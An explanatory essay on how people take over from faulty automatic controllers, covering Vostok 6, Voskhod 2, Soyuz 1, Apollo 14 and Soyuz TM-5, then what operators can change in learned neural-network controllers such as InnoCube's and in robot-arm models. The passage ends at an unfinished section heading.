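# Human takeover of faulty automatic controllers: from Vostok 6 to learned control systems

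## What does it mean to take over from an automatic controller?

The Soviet cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space, told reporters in 2013 that an error in Vostok 6's automatic descent program would have sent the spacecraft into a higher orbit instead of back to Earth. According to Interfax's *Tereshkova confesses descent error could have sent her higher into space*, she said the problem arose on the first day of the flight in June 1963 and that she resolved it by entering new data into the computer.

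Automatic controllers now run much of the machinery that people once ran by hand, from household heating to airliners and satellites. A controller is a device or program that reads measurements and issues commands to a physical system. When one goes wrong, a person can sometimes correct it, replace it or switch it off while the system is running, and any such step is a takeover. Designers often rely on takeover as a fallback, a way to keep the system safe when its normal controller can no longer be trusted. For most of the history of automation, people wrote the controllers themselves, as wiring, rules or equations. In 2025, trained neural networks that nobody had written line by line steered a robot inside the International Space Station and turned a small satellite in orbit. Tereshkova's remedy, which was to spot the wrong value and put in the right one, is simple and quick. Whether it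 works for a neural network depends on whether a person can find a wrong value in the network and a place to enter the right one.

### The control loop

In a control loop, a sensor measures a quantity in the physical system, the controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command, an actuator carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* explains this with a household furnace. Suppose it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 65°F. As long as the room is colder than that, the thermostat keeps the gas valve open. Once the room gets slightly warmer than 65°F, the valve shuts and the house slowly cools. The furnace lights again a little below 65°F.

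An automatic controller uses three kinds of values. The measurement is the sensor's reading, such as 63°F in the living room. The target value is the 65°F that somebody chose. A parameter determines how the controller responds, such as how far the room must cool below the target before the furnace turns back on, and most householders never see it. People can work out and enter more than one kind of value, so the term "supplied parameters" covers any value that people give to a controller or its operator, such as the length of an engine burn, a route, or a target attitude (the direction a craft should point).

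It matters which of these numbers is wrong. One of the textbook's authors put new ovens against a kitchen wall that had the thermostat on its other side. When dinner was baking on a cold day, the ovens warmed the wall, the thermostat kept the furnace off, and the author froze in the study. The controller wasn't broken, but it was measuring a wall that was warmer than the rest of the house. Somebody offset the error by setting the target higher than the temperature they wanted. This was a small takeover, and it worked because the author knew about the ovens.

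### Engineered and learned controllers

In an engineered controller, somebody chose the rule that turns measurements into commands, and anyone who has the rule can calculate what a change will do. The same textbook works through a cruise control for a car in which each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each per cent of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. The controller sets the throttle angle *u* to ten times the gap between the target speed *r* and the measured speed *y*:

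*u* = 10(*r* − *y*)

The car responds with *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*, where *w* is the grade in per cent. Put the two together and the speed settles at

*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*) / 101

A driver who sets the speed to 65 mph on a flat road therefore gets about 64.4, and the equation shows that setting it to 65.65 would correct this. A mistake in the rule would be just as easy to trace. If a programmer had typed 1 instead of 10, the car would settle at 59 mph on the flat, and an engineer could work out why by hand.

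A learned controller has a neural network in place of that rule. The network is a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. Training sets the numbers in these calculations, called weights, which determine how the network behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, a review of 203 papers, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) write the simplest arrangement as *u* = π<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where the command *u* is the output of the network π for the input *s*, given its weights θ. This formula is even shorter than the one for cruise control, but θ stands for thousands of numbers, and an operator can't read any meaning from them individually.

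The German satellite InnoCube has flown with both an engineered controller and a learned one. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the engineered control law, which uses two hand-tuned gains, one acting on the pointing error and one on the speed of rotation, plus a scale factor for one axis. The neural network that replaced it in tests has 39 inputs, three layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, one for each of the wheels that turn the satellite. If every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, as is usual, the network has roughly 11,000 weights. An engineer can predict what the satellite will do if a gain is doubled, but nobody can do the same for a single weight in the network.

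Engineers usually train such a network in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. The US Naval Research Laboratory did this for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that moves around the space station using electric fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart et al., 2025) describes the method. The task was to reach a given position and orientation. The network received the remaining error in each, along with the robot's linear and angular velocity, and put out a force and a torque. It was trained with a score, called the reward, that rose when the robot got closer to its goal and fell when it moved fast. The training program ran many simulated robots at once, added up the rewards, and repeatedly adjusted the network's weights to make high-scoring commands more likely. The team also varied the goal and, in some experiments,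 the robot's mass, so that the network would not depend on one set of conditions.

This method, reinforcement learning, searches for the weights θ that maximize the expected value of *r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …, where each *r* is the reward at one time step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The engineers write the reward and build the simulator, and the training finds the rule. If the rule is bad, the mistake may be in the reward, the simulator's physics or the range of conditions the team thought to vary, and nobody could fix any of these by retyping a value aboard the craft.

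The contrast is weaker in systems that combine learned and conventional control. A network may only add a correction to a conventional controller's command or set a target speed for it to follow, which leaves an engineered part that a person can still access. Lu and colleagues found many such hybrids, though most of the evidence for them still comes from simulation.

### Three kinds of takeover

The mildest intervention is to correct the data and leave the automation in charge, as when someone resets the thermostat. The person needs no skill at steering, but the correction works only if the rest of the controller is sound, because the same machinery will act on the new value.

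A person can also switch to another controller, which takes less understanding of the fault but more trust in the replacement. A similar switch, made by software rather than a person, occurred on Astrobee on 27 May 2025, during the first flight test of the trained network. When the robot's position error passed a preset threshold during a docking attempt, the software dropped the network and returned to the robot's ordinary controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suspect the robot's estimate of its own position. If they are right, the switch did not fix the fault, because the ordinary controller relies on the same estimate. The switch was still enough because the robot could safely stay where it was, which an aircraft or a car in the fast lane cannot do.

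Finally, a person can operate the system by hand, reading the instruments and working out the commands. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a crew who have entered all the data for an automatic landing on one runway when air traffic control, because of a strong wind, sends them to the opposite end. That approach has no equipment for automatic landing. The autopilot is working properly, but no value the pilots could enter would help, so they disconnect it and fly by hand over mountains, under time pressure. These forms of takeover can overlap. On some aircraft, Inagaki notes, pilots can add their own force to the controls while the autopilot keeps flying.

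"I put the new data in and it worked fine," Tereshkova told reporters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First woman in space*. The caption to Science Museum's *Vostok 6 descent module* says instead that ground control transmitted a new program. In both accounts, the automation stayed in charge. Flying by hand was a separate option on Vostok. The historian Gerovitch, in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, lists only two manual functions open to the cosmonaut in an emergency: turning the spacecraft to the correct attitude and firing the retrorocket, the engine that slows the craft so that it leaves orbit. Boris Chertok, a leading designer of the programme's control systems, told a sharply different story from Tereshkova's, as The Moscow Times (2013) reported, so it isn't certain what happened on the flight. The remedy she described is still a clear example of correcting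 the data.

### Five conditions

A takeover works only if somebody notices the fault, locates it well enough to act, has an input whose effect is known, and has the time and skill to use it. The questions that follow test these conditions, first on spacecraft with engineered controllers and then on networks.

The list adapts a scheme from spacecraft engineering. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, treats fault handling as a series of steps, from detecting the fault and diagnosing it to choosing a response and carrying it out. Each step has a probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, and the chance of saving the mission is the product of these probabilities. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, all five succeed about 59% of the time. Because the probabilities multiply, doing well on four conditions can't make up for failing badly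 on the fifth.

Research on human oversight of AI has produced a similar list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (not being tired or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job well. These may be enough for someone reviewing loan applications, but someone in a falling spacecraft also needs time to act, which the list leaves out.

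*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that automatic control can make a failure hard to notice by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the system is beyond saving. Taking over from a healthy controller is also a mistake, because it adds a risk that was not there before. Johnson and colleagues count false alarms as a drawback of any detection system for much the same reason.

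A person can locate a fault without finding its cause. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a spacecraft turns too slowly. A thruster valve may have stuck shut, debris may have blocked a propellant line, or an isolation valve may have closed. In every case, the response is to switch to the other set of thrusters. How much a person must know depends on the kind of takeover. Someone correcting data must find out which value is wrong and what it should be. Someone switching controllers only needs to know that the replacement does not share the fault, and someone flying by hand must know which instruments are still reliable. Tereshkova's remedy, correcting the data, therefore requires the most knowledge of the three, though it takes little manual work.

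The input has to change the system itself, in a way the person can predict. The feedback textbook tells a story, probably apocryphal, about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap, which lowered the reading but left the batch dangerously hot. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make the more general point that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. The person must also be able to reach the input. Gerovitch writes that on the first Vostok flight, designers put a digital lock on manual orientation for re-entry in case Yuri Gagarin lost his psychological stability, and left the combination on board in a sealed envelope.

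An operator must notice the fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and act before the damage is done, and a slow diagnosis can use up all the available time. Bainbridge argued that only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that runs its course within a few seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. NASA acknowledges in its software engineering handbook that engineers cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and that recovery is sometimes impossible even when they can.

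Bainbridge distinguished the manual skill of steadying a process from the mental skill of diagnosing it. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for years may have become inexperienced again. Even prompt and correct action can not be enough. Inagaki describes a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, in which the pilots of a Boeing 757 began to climb as soon as a ground-proximity warning sounded but did not retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent.

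## What made other spacecraft takeovers work?

The accounts of Vostok 6 contradict each other, so the flight is a poor guide to what a successful takeover needs. Four other flights are better documented. On Voskhod 2 and Soyuz 1, cosmonauts pointed the spacecraft by hand after the automatic system blocked retrofire, the burn that takes a craft out of orbit. On Apollo 14, the crew keyed numbers into the computer to get around a faulty switch. On Soyuz TM-5, people on the ground and on board both intervened, and their combined actions almost stranded the crew in orbit permanently.

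### Voskhod 2: pointing by hand

Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov were due to land on 19 March 1965, the day after Leonov made the first spacewalk. The automatic system had to turn Voskhod 2 tail first before the engine could fire. Zak's *Voskhod-2 lands in the wild* explains that it failed to do so, apparently because of a problem in the equipment that sensed the Sun's direction. The engine therefore didn't fire, and the craft remained in orbit.

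This was a safer failure than the one a month earlier on Kosmos 57, an unmanned test of the same design. According to the space history website Drew Ex Machina, two tracking stations sent Kosmos 57 the same command at the same time, and its control system interpreted the pair as an order to fire the engine. The engine fired while the craft was pointing the wrong way, and Kosmos 57 stayed in orbit until its self-destruct charges blew it up.

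It isn't clear who noticed the fault on Voskhod 2. In Zak's account, Belyayev radioed that the automatic burn had not worked, and officials on the ground ordered manual control after a short, tense discussion. Leonov, in *The Nightmare of Voskhod 2*, recalled seeing the fault on the instruments five minutes before the burn, and said the crew switched off the automatic landing program themselves. When they next made contact, Gagarin asked where they had landed. Either way, Belyayev had to turn the craft by hand on the next orbit and press the ignition button at a set time.

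The cabin made this awkward. Voskhod was a Vostok capsule that engineers had converted for a larger crew by turning the seats 90 degrees, but they had not moved the control panel or the Vzor, the window sight that showed which way the craft was pointing. Belyayev had to lie across both seats to use the sight while Leonov held him in place. Both men then had to get back into their seats, because their weight shifted the craft's centre of gravity and could push it off line during the burn.

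According to Drew Ex Machina, getting back took 46 seconds, and the engine fired at 11:36:27 Moscow time. Zak gives the planned time as 11:35:44, which makes the delay 43 seconds, so the two accounts nearly agree. A spacecraft in low orbit covers about 7.8 km every second:

46 s × 7.8 km/s ≈ 359 km

Many accounts of the flight put the miss at 386 km. If that is right, the delay explains more than 90% of it. But Zak gives more than 800 km and Drew Ex Machina gives 2,000 km, and the delay can't account for either. Zak blames the shifted centre of gravity, saying that both men were apparently still out of their seats when Belyayev pressed the button, but Leonov wrote that they had returned to them.

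Some of the disagreement may come from measuring the miss against different targets. The Earth turns about 22.5 degrees during a 90-minute orbit, so waiting one more orbit moves the landing point roughly 1,600 km west at the latitude of northern Kazakhstan, close to the 1,500 km that Leonov expected. A miss measured from the original site would therefore include the shift the crew had already accepted as well as the error in the burn.

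The takeover left the crew in a snowbound forest for two nights, where the temperature fell to −25°C. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, was still chairing a meeting about the cause of the fault on 8 July, almost four months later. Belyayev had been able to take over without knowing the cause, because he needed to know only that the craft was pointing the wrong way and that the sight, the thrusters and the engine still worked.

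### Soyuz 1: an improvised way to hold an attitude

In April 1967, Vladimir Komarov had a similar problem, alone, on the first crewed flight of the Soyuz. One of the systems for finding the craft's attitude had failed. Another, which sensed the flow of ions past the craft, might not work where ions were scarce. Pointing by hand was difficult too, because at the first chance to land Komarov would be over the dark side of the Earth, unable to see the horizon clearly. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes how those on the ground argued at length before choosing the ion sensor as the least dangerous option. Komarov tested it beforehand, and it seemed to work.

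The engine was supposed to start at 02:56 Moscow time on 24 April and burn for 146 seconds, but it never lit. Soyuz 1 had flown into a patch with too few ions for the sensor to detect, and the control system correctly prohibited the burn. Ground controllers noticed from tracking data that the orbit had not changed, and Komarov confirmed the failure when he was back in radio contact. His earlier trial had shown only that the sensor worked in the conditions at that time.

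Ground controllers then gave Komarov a procedure that nobody had tested on a mission and that he had never trained for. He was to point the craft by hand in daylight, while he could see the horizon. Before the craft entered the Earth's shadow, he would switch to the gyroscopes, which could hold that attitude in the dark without an outside reference. Once back in daylight, he would check the attitude, correct it if necessary and fire the engine.

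The first attempt failed. Komarov switched on the manual system 12 minutes behind schedule and reported that the craft was not turning. He suspected the thrusters were not firing, because they seemed to be using no fuel. On the next orbit, Gagarin read him revised instructions with a time for each step. The second attempt worked, and the engine started at 05:57:15, one second off the planned time and three hours after the failed automatic burn. The batteries would have lasted only a couple more orbits.

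After Komarov took over, the burn put the capsule on a proper path to Earth. He died because the main parachute then failed to open and the reserve did not fill with air, so the capsule hit the ground at 35 to 40 metres per second.

### Apollo 14: changing numbers in a running program

Apollo 14 comes closer to what Tereshkova described, because the crew corrected the automation by entering data. A few hours before Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were due to land on the Moon in February 1971, ground controllers saw a signal that normally meant someone had pressed the abort button in the lunar module, but nobody had. The signal disappeared when the astronauts tapped the panel, then later came back. Engineers on the ground traced it to one set of contacts in the switch, according to Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*.

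The false signal had no effect in orbit, but during the descent it would have sent the module straight back up. That would have ended the mission but left the astronauts safe. Don Eyles, a programmer at MIT, had written the code that monitored the button. He recalled in *In Their Own Words* that a colleague fetched him at about 1 a.m. and they went to a nearby office that had a listing of the exact software on board.

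*Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009) explains that the computer checked a one-bit setting called LETABORT every quarter of a second. This setting was on whenever aborts were allowed. If it was on and the button signal was present, the computer started an abort program, unless one was already running. It checked for that by reading MODEREG, the memory location that held the number of the current program.

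Turning LETABORT off before ignition was not enough, because the computer turned it on again automatically 0.2 seconds after the engine started. The crew would have needed several seconds to turn it off again, and a false signal during that time would have ended the landing. Eyles saw that he could avoid this risk by making the computer register that an abort was already under way. If Mitchell put the number of an abort program, 71, into MODEREG before ignition, the abort button would have no effect.

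Other parts of the software used MODEREG too. Unless MODEREG contained 63, the landing program's number, the computer would not bring the engine up to full thrust after 26 seconds or turn on ZOOMFLAG, the setting that allowed guidance to begin steering. MODEREG also affected how much the computer relied on the landing radar. During program 63, it gave the radar's height reading no weight at 50,000 feet and gradually increased that to 35% by 10,000 feet. With 71 in MODEREG, it would have applied the full 35% from the start, which would have made the ride rough.

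The team tested the idea on a simulator that combined a real guidance computer with machines that imitated the spacecraft's flight. Drake (1971), in *LM Hybrid Simulator Support of The Apollo 14 Mission*, records that engineers in Cambridge and Houston proposed five fixes and tried three. In the first run of Eyles's method, the abort button had no effect, but the simulated module crashed. Nobody had turned on ZOOMFLAG, so guidance never started and the module held its initial attitude all the way down. The engineers added the missing step, and the next landing succeeded. They then tried pushing the throttle two seconds early and forcing the computer to restart, and neither caused trouble. They finished about 20 minutes before the real ignition.

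On the spacecraft's keypad, a "verb" was a code for an action and a "noun" was a code for the data it acted on. The computer took these entries in base eight, in which 71 is written as 107 and 63 as 77.

| When | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before ignition | Mitchell keys Verb 21, Noun 1, then 1010 and 107 | MODEREG holds 71, so the computer ignores the abort button |
| Just after ignition | The computer turns LETABORT on | None, while MODEREG holds 71 |
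| 26 seconds after ignition | Shepard pushes the throttle to full | Replaces the automatic increase in thrust |
| Next | Mitchell keys Verb 25, Noun 7, then 101, 200 and 1 | Turns ZOOMFLAG on, and guidance begins to steer |
| Next | Mitchell keys Verb 25, Noun 7, then 105, 400 and 0 | Turns LETABORT off, which disables the button |
| Next | Mitchell keys Verb 21, Noun 1, then 1010 and 77 | MODEREG holds 63 again, so the radar gets its proper weight |
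| Last | Shepard moves the throttle to minimum | Guidance takes over the engine |

Eyles counted 61 keystrokes, and every one had to be right because they changed the computer's memory directly. Shepard was two seconds late with the throttle. Mitchell finished turning off LETABORT 38 seconds after that, and the landing continued normally. With LETABORT off, the abort button didn't work, so if the crew had needed to abort, Mitchell would first have had to key in another sequence to turn LETABORT back on.

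Supplying a parameter requires knowing what the program will do with it, and Eyles could choose the right number because he could look that up. When the team overlooked a consequence, they found it in the simulator in time to add a step. MIT's engineers later turned the idea into a general method. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* describes short pieces of code, tested for Apollo 17, that could be loaded into unused memory to deal with particular malfunctions.

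### Soyuz TM-5: when intervention made things worse

Vladimir Lyakhov and Abdul Ahad Mohmand left the Mir space station in September 1988. As crews then normally did to save fuel, they discarded part of their spacecraft before firing the engine to leave orbit. That section held the toilet, most of the food and the docking equipment, so they could no longer return to Mir.

At the scheduled time, the Earth-horizon sensor could not confirm the craft's attitude, so the engine stayed off. Seven minutes later the sensor detected the correct attitude and the engine fired, far too late. Lyakhov rightly shut it down after three seconds (Portree, 1995, *Mir Hardware Heritage*). The cosmonaut Alexander Misurkin writes in *Less Than a Minute to Disaster. And a Lesson from Dzhanibekov* (2026) that every second of delay moves the landing point by 8 km. At that rate, a seven-minute delay would move it about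 3,400 km, much more than the 700 to 800 km that the Soviet newspaper Izvestia reported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Drama in Space*. Both Misurkin and Izvestia wrote that the crew might have come down in China.

On the second attempt, about three hours later, the engine stopped after six or seven seconds instead of burning for 230. Portree writes that, unknown to the crew and mission control, the guidance computer was using docking software left over from a mission in June. Spacefacts' *Human Orbital Spaceflights* also mentions an old docking program, but links it only to the second burn. At the time, the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Cosmonauts Return Safely on 3rd Attempt* (1988) that a cosmonaut at mission control had told journalists the automatic equipment had not fully reset after the first try. Misurkin blames a new program from the ground with far too small a value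 for the braking burn.

These descriptions could refer to the same mistake, since a docking program might well call for a short burn, but that is a guess. In each, the computer was following instructions that people had loaded or had failed to clear. The engine worked, and by Misurkin's account it followed the program exactly.

Lyakhov then made the problem worse by restarting the engine by hand, and it kept cutting out. Misurkin says the procedure was to shut down the computer, stop everything else and wait for contact with the ground. In Portree's account, the computer stopped this manual burn after 60 seconds. At a news conference the day after landing, Lyakhov admitted the error and said he had badly wanted to get down, though he knew that restarting the engine would cause complications. A deputy flight chief said there had been no need to hurry because backup landing sites were available,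 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soyuz Skipper Admits He Made an Error*.

While Lyakhov worked on the engine, the computer was counting down to jettison the module that contained the engine and oxygen supply. It normally did this after the braking burn ended, but the crew were still in orbit. Without the module, they would have had no way to return and would have run out of air.

Lyakhov stopped the countdown with about a minute left, but it isn't certain who alerted him. Misurkin credits mission control, which saw the problem in data from the spacecraft as soon as contact resumed. Oberg (1999), in *Secrets of Soyuz*, credits Mohmand with noticing the timer on the control panel. Oberg also writes that Lyakhov sat still and waited for instructions after the engine stopped, but Lyakhov himself admitted restarting it. This conflict weakens Oberg's account, although Mohmand may still have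 noticed the timer.

Oberg's explanation of the countdown is still worth taking seriously. He says Lyakhov had told the computer to carry on despite an earlier automatic shutdown, and that command was still in force when the engine stopped again. The computer therefore went on to the next step of the descent, even though the spacecraft was not descending. RussianSpaceWeb's *Mir's close calls* also attributes the countdown to leftover instructions, but says they came from the ground. In both accounts, an intervention meant to get past one fault had disabled the protection against the next one.

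Mission control delayed the landing by a day and reprogrammed the computer, and the third attempt worked. The two men had spent 26 hours stranded in their seats, with air for less than two days. Afterwards, Soyuz crews kept the living section attached until after the braking burn.

### Does any case break the pattern?

The successful takeovers relied on people who knew the design. Eyles had written the code he needed to bypass, and the designers of Soyuz 1 helped choose between its attitude systems. People could also tell what state the spacecraft was in. For Apollo 14, they had a program listing and the numbers in memory. On Soyuz 1 the evidence was cruder, but the unchanged orbit showed that the engine had not fired, and Komarov suspected from the unused fuel that the thrusters weren't working.

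Reproducing the fault on the ground mattered less consistently. Apollo 14's engineers could rehearse the whole landing with the abort signal on, while Voskhod 2 came home months before the investigation into its fault ended. Belyayev and Komarov did not need to know why the automatic system had failed, because they did its job by eye. Mitchell, however, was changing values in a program that would keep flying the spacecraft, and one number affected several parts of it. Reprogramming Soyuz TM-5 between its first two attempts carried the same risk, and the mistake became apparent only when the engine stopped.

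Apollo 11 fits the pattern less well, because Neil Armstrong had neither a diagnosis nor much time. During the landing in July 1969, the guidance computer repeatedly ran out of processing time and raised alarms. Armstrong switched to a semi-manual mode that put less load on the computer, and flew for 2 minutes and 20 seconds without another alarm before landing. The engineer who worked out the cause did not get through to his colleagues in Houston until the next morning. But the computer had given a warning, and Eyles and his colleagues had designed its software to restart and continue with the essential work, so Armstrong could land without repairing anything first.

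A pilot can also manage without help from the ground if there is somewhere safe to go. When the automatic docking system of Soyuz TM-8 malfunctioned 4 metres from Mir in 1989, Alexander Viktorenko took manual control, backed away to 20 metres and docked by hand. Vasili Tsibliyev was already flying by hand when Soyuz TM-17 collided with Mir in 1994. Portree traces the collision to a switch that had disabled his control lever for braking and acceleration. Tsibliyev used his other lever to steer past the solar panels and antennas, but he could not avoid the station.

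Time helped most when people used it to check what they were about to do. Voskhod 2 could wait an orbit, and Soyuz 1 could wait about three hours. Apollo 14's engineers had about four hours before the descent and spent most of that time in the simulator. Lyakhov could also have waited. Misurkin, who has commanded a Soyuz, attributes the decision to restart the engine to tunnel vision after hours strapped into a seat and repeated unexplained failures. Once Lyakhov stopped trying to land that day, mission control had time to find and correct the error.

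## What can a person change in a learned controller?

The Apollo 14 crew worked around a faulty switch because Don Eyles could read the program and predict how it would respond to each number they typed. A learned controller also has some numbers that people can set with a predictable result, such as the direction in which a satellite should point. People can't set its weights this way, and an engineered controller with one wrong value helps show why.

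### One wrong sign

Engineers often use a rule like this to point a satellite:

torque = −*K*<sub>p</sub> × angle error − *K*<sub>d</sub> × turning rate

The first term pushes the satellite back towards its target, and pushes harder the further off it is. The second term is a brake that keeps it from swinging past. Take a satellite on which one unit of torque changes the turning rate by 1° per second every second, with *K*<sub>p</sub> set to 0.04 and *K*<sub>d</sub> to 0.4. If it is at rest and 10° to the right of its target, the rule gives

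torque = −0.04 × 10 − 0.4 × 0 = −0.4

The minus sign means a push to the left, which is correct. If someone had entered *K*<sub>p</sub> as −0.04, the torque would be +0.4, so the satellite would turn further right and the push would grow with the error.

| Time | Error with *K*<sub>p</sub> = 0.04 | Error with *K*<sub>p</sub> = −0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10° | 10° |
| 10 seconds | 4.1° | 20° |
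| 20 seconds | 0.9° | 45° |
| 30 seconds | 0.2° | 102° |

An engineer who saw a satellite start from rest and turn away from its target would immediately suspect the sign of *K*<sub>p</sub>. If the correct value arrived after 20 seconds, the satellite would by then be 45° off target and turning at 3.7° per second. The torque would change to about −3.3, and the satellite would be within 1° of its target about 30 seconds later. The engineer could calculate all of this before sending the correction.

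The same kind of correction can make up for a hardware fault. If a technician had wired a wheel backwards, both terms would push the wrong way, and reversing the sign of both gains for that wheel would fix the problem without anyone touching the satellite.

InnoCube's classical rule has the same two terms, with gains of 670 and 2,500 in its own units. Djebko and colleagues also include a factor of +1 or −1 that makes the satellite turn the shorter way round.

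### The network on InnoCube

In October 2025, the team began testing a neural network in place of this rule. The network computes new torque commands for the wheels once a second. Its 39 inputs include the errors in attitude and turning rate for the current and previous seconds, and the last commands sent to the wheels. These inputs cover everything the classical rule uses, but no single weight among the network's thousands serves as *K*<sub>p</sub>.

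The team trained the network entirely in simulation. The reward was highest when the satellite stayed within about 1° of its target, and lower when it was only getting closer. Fast rotation and jerky commands reduced the reward. To prepare the network for differences between the simulator and the real satellite, the team varied how hard the satellite was to turn by up to 15% and added sensor noise based on measurements from a vacuum chamber. The last round of training lasted a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

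The real satellite still differed from the simulated one. Its wheels sometimes did not respond to commands at low speed, and they could take 20 seconds to respond after power-on. The speed sensors reported sudden jumps in speed that had not happened. On 8 December, one wheel twice stopped responding for several seconds during a turn, and the satellite needed 132 seconds to settle. In a more typical series of seven turns, it settled in 66 seconds on average, compared with 34 in a simulation of the same turns.

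The network was more accurate than the classical rule. Djebko and colleagues counted a turn as successful if the satellite stayed within 1° of its target on every axis for at least 15 seconds. By this measure, the network succeeded in all 13 turns across two test series, and the classical rule in 5. The comparison favored the network, because InnoCube's most demanding task required an accuracy of only 17° and nobody had retuned the classical rule after launch. Both results also relied on the satellite's own gyroscope, with no outside reference, so a gyroscope error would not have shown up in either score.

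A separate program, the Safety Cage, limited the speed of the wheels and the torque on them. It would also switch off the controller if the satellite turned faster than 20° per second. Switching it off was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and can keep its battery charged while tumbling. Each unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes. No test triggered a shutdown.

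### Five things people can alter

| What people change | Can they predict the effect? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes, if it resembles the targets used in training | One command |
| Sensor calibration | Yes, by arithmetic | One command, once someone has worked out the error |
| Limits and modes | Partly: the limit holds, but the network's behaviour near it needs testing | One command |
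| Spoken or written instruction | Only for the kinds of instruction used in training | Seconds to minutes |
| Weights | Only by testing | Hours to weeks |

InnoCube's operators specify a target attitude with four numbers. In one series in December, they commanded a different turn every 150 seconds, and the network completed all six. If they had sent a wrong target, the network would have turned the satellite to it just as accurately, and sending the right four numbers would have fixed the error. Tereshkova described the same kind of fault on Vostok 6, where the automation worked but had the wrong data. Her remedy, correcting the data, works as well on a neural network as on an engineered controller, and the operator doesn't need to understand the network's weights.

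Calibration can be just as simple to correct. After launch, the team calculated that InnoCube's gyroscope was wrong by 0.76° per second on one axis. Without correction, the satellite's estimate of its attitude would drift by about 46° every minute, and either controller would turn the satellite to follow that estimate. The team fixed this by adding a constant to each reading. They needed data from orbit and some computation to find the constant, but its effect was clear beforehand.

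A person can cap the torque so that no larger command reaches the wheels, but a network trained without the cap may not steer well under it. The team faced this problem when it tightened the safety limits shortly before the first test. Its network had been trained with no limit on turning rate, so on a long turn it might have exceeded 20° per second, and the Safety Cage would have switched it off. The network worked on 30 October, settling in 114 seconds, but the team still retrained it with a penalty for turning too fast. Operators can also change modes, for instance by going back to the classical rule, but this helps only if the replacement is sound.

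Some systems let people set limits in ordinary language. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 review, describes one that uses spoken or written feedback to update a robot's safety constraints while the robot is operating.

The weights are hard to correct. If the network turned InnoCube the wrong way from every starting attitude, an engineer could multiply its three outputs by −1, much like correcting the sign of *K*<sub>p</sub>. But if it turned the wrong way only from some attitudes, when one wheel was nearly at rest, reversing the outputs would spoil all the turns that had been right. Editing a weight would be no better, because each weight helps calculate every command and no single value represents the direction of turn when the wheel is slow.

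People can retrain a learned controller. They have to find the conditions in which the network fails, add them to the simulator, train and test a new network, and upload it. The last step is easy on InnoCube because the network fits in a file of about 105 kB, the satellite can store several such files, and operators can choose one by command. The retrained network was in use by 8 December, 39 days after the first test.

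The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) points out that tuning a classical controller by hand can take months or years. Retraining may therefore produce a good controller sooner, but it is slow when a person wants to change only one thing about a controller that is already flying.

Finetuning can be quicker for robot arms. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) reports training only selected parts of the network, which took about three hours with 20 demonstrations. Success rates on five real tasks ranged from 17.5% to 90%. Komarov had about three hours between the failed burn on Soyuz 1 and the successful one, but he would also have needed 20 demonstrations and time to test the result.

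### Telling a robot what it did wrong

The robot arms in this research run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An instruction such as "put the milk in the basket" states the target in words, so it might seem as easy to correct as InnoCube's four numbers.

Changing a robot's instruction works only if the robot hasn't gone far. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, gave a simulated arm one task and changed the instruction after three short batches of movements. The arm completed the new task in only 7% of runs, because its training had never covered that task from the positions the first one had left it in. When the software first made the arm retrace its movements, success rose to 91%. With a second model, it rose from 20% to 100%. A person can therefore still correct a wrong target, but may first have to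 bring the machine back to a position its training covered, and a spacecraft halfway through a burn can't retrace its path.

Correcting the movement itself is harder. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a constant error to every motor command, which pushed the arm off course. The arm succeeded in 9% of runs without help, and in none when they added a correction to the instruction, along the lines of "push right, slightly". The correction changed how the arm moved, but a correction for the opposite error changed it in the same way. The controller had been trained on instructions about tasks, but on none about how to adjust a movement.

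Success rose to 87% after the team trained the movement-producing part of the network to use such corrections. The training used 840 practice runs and reduced performance when nothing was wrong from 96% to 89%. The experiment ran in simulation, with an AI model (Claude Opus 5.5) watching the arm and writing the corrections, so it doesn't show that a person could do the same.

Zhang and colleagues also subtracted the AI model's estimate of the error from the original network's commands. They included this test only for comparison, but its result is the most useful one for human takeover. With no extra training, subtraction raised success to 84% under the constant error. When the error was random but stayed fixed during each run, subtraction reached 93%, against 84% for the trained network. Correcting the commands with a plain number outside the network therefore worked about as well as teaching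 the network to use words, provided someone knows what form the error takes and what units the commands are in.

### One sentence from a person

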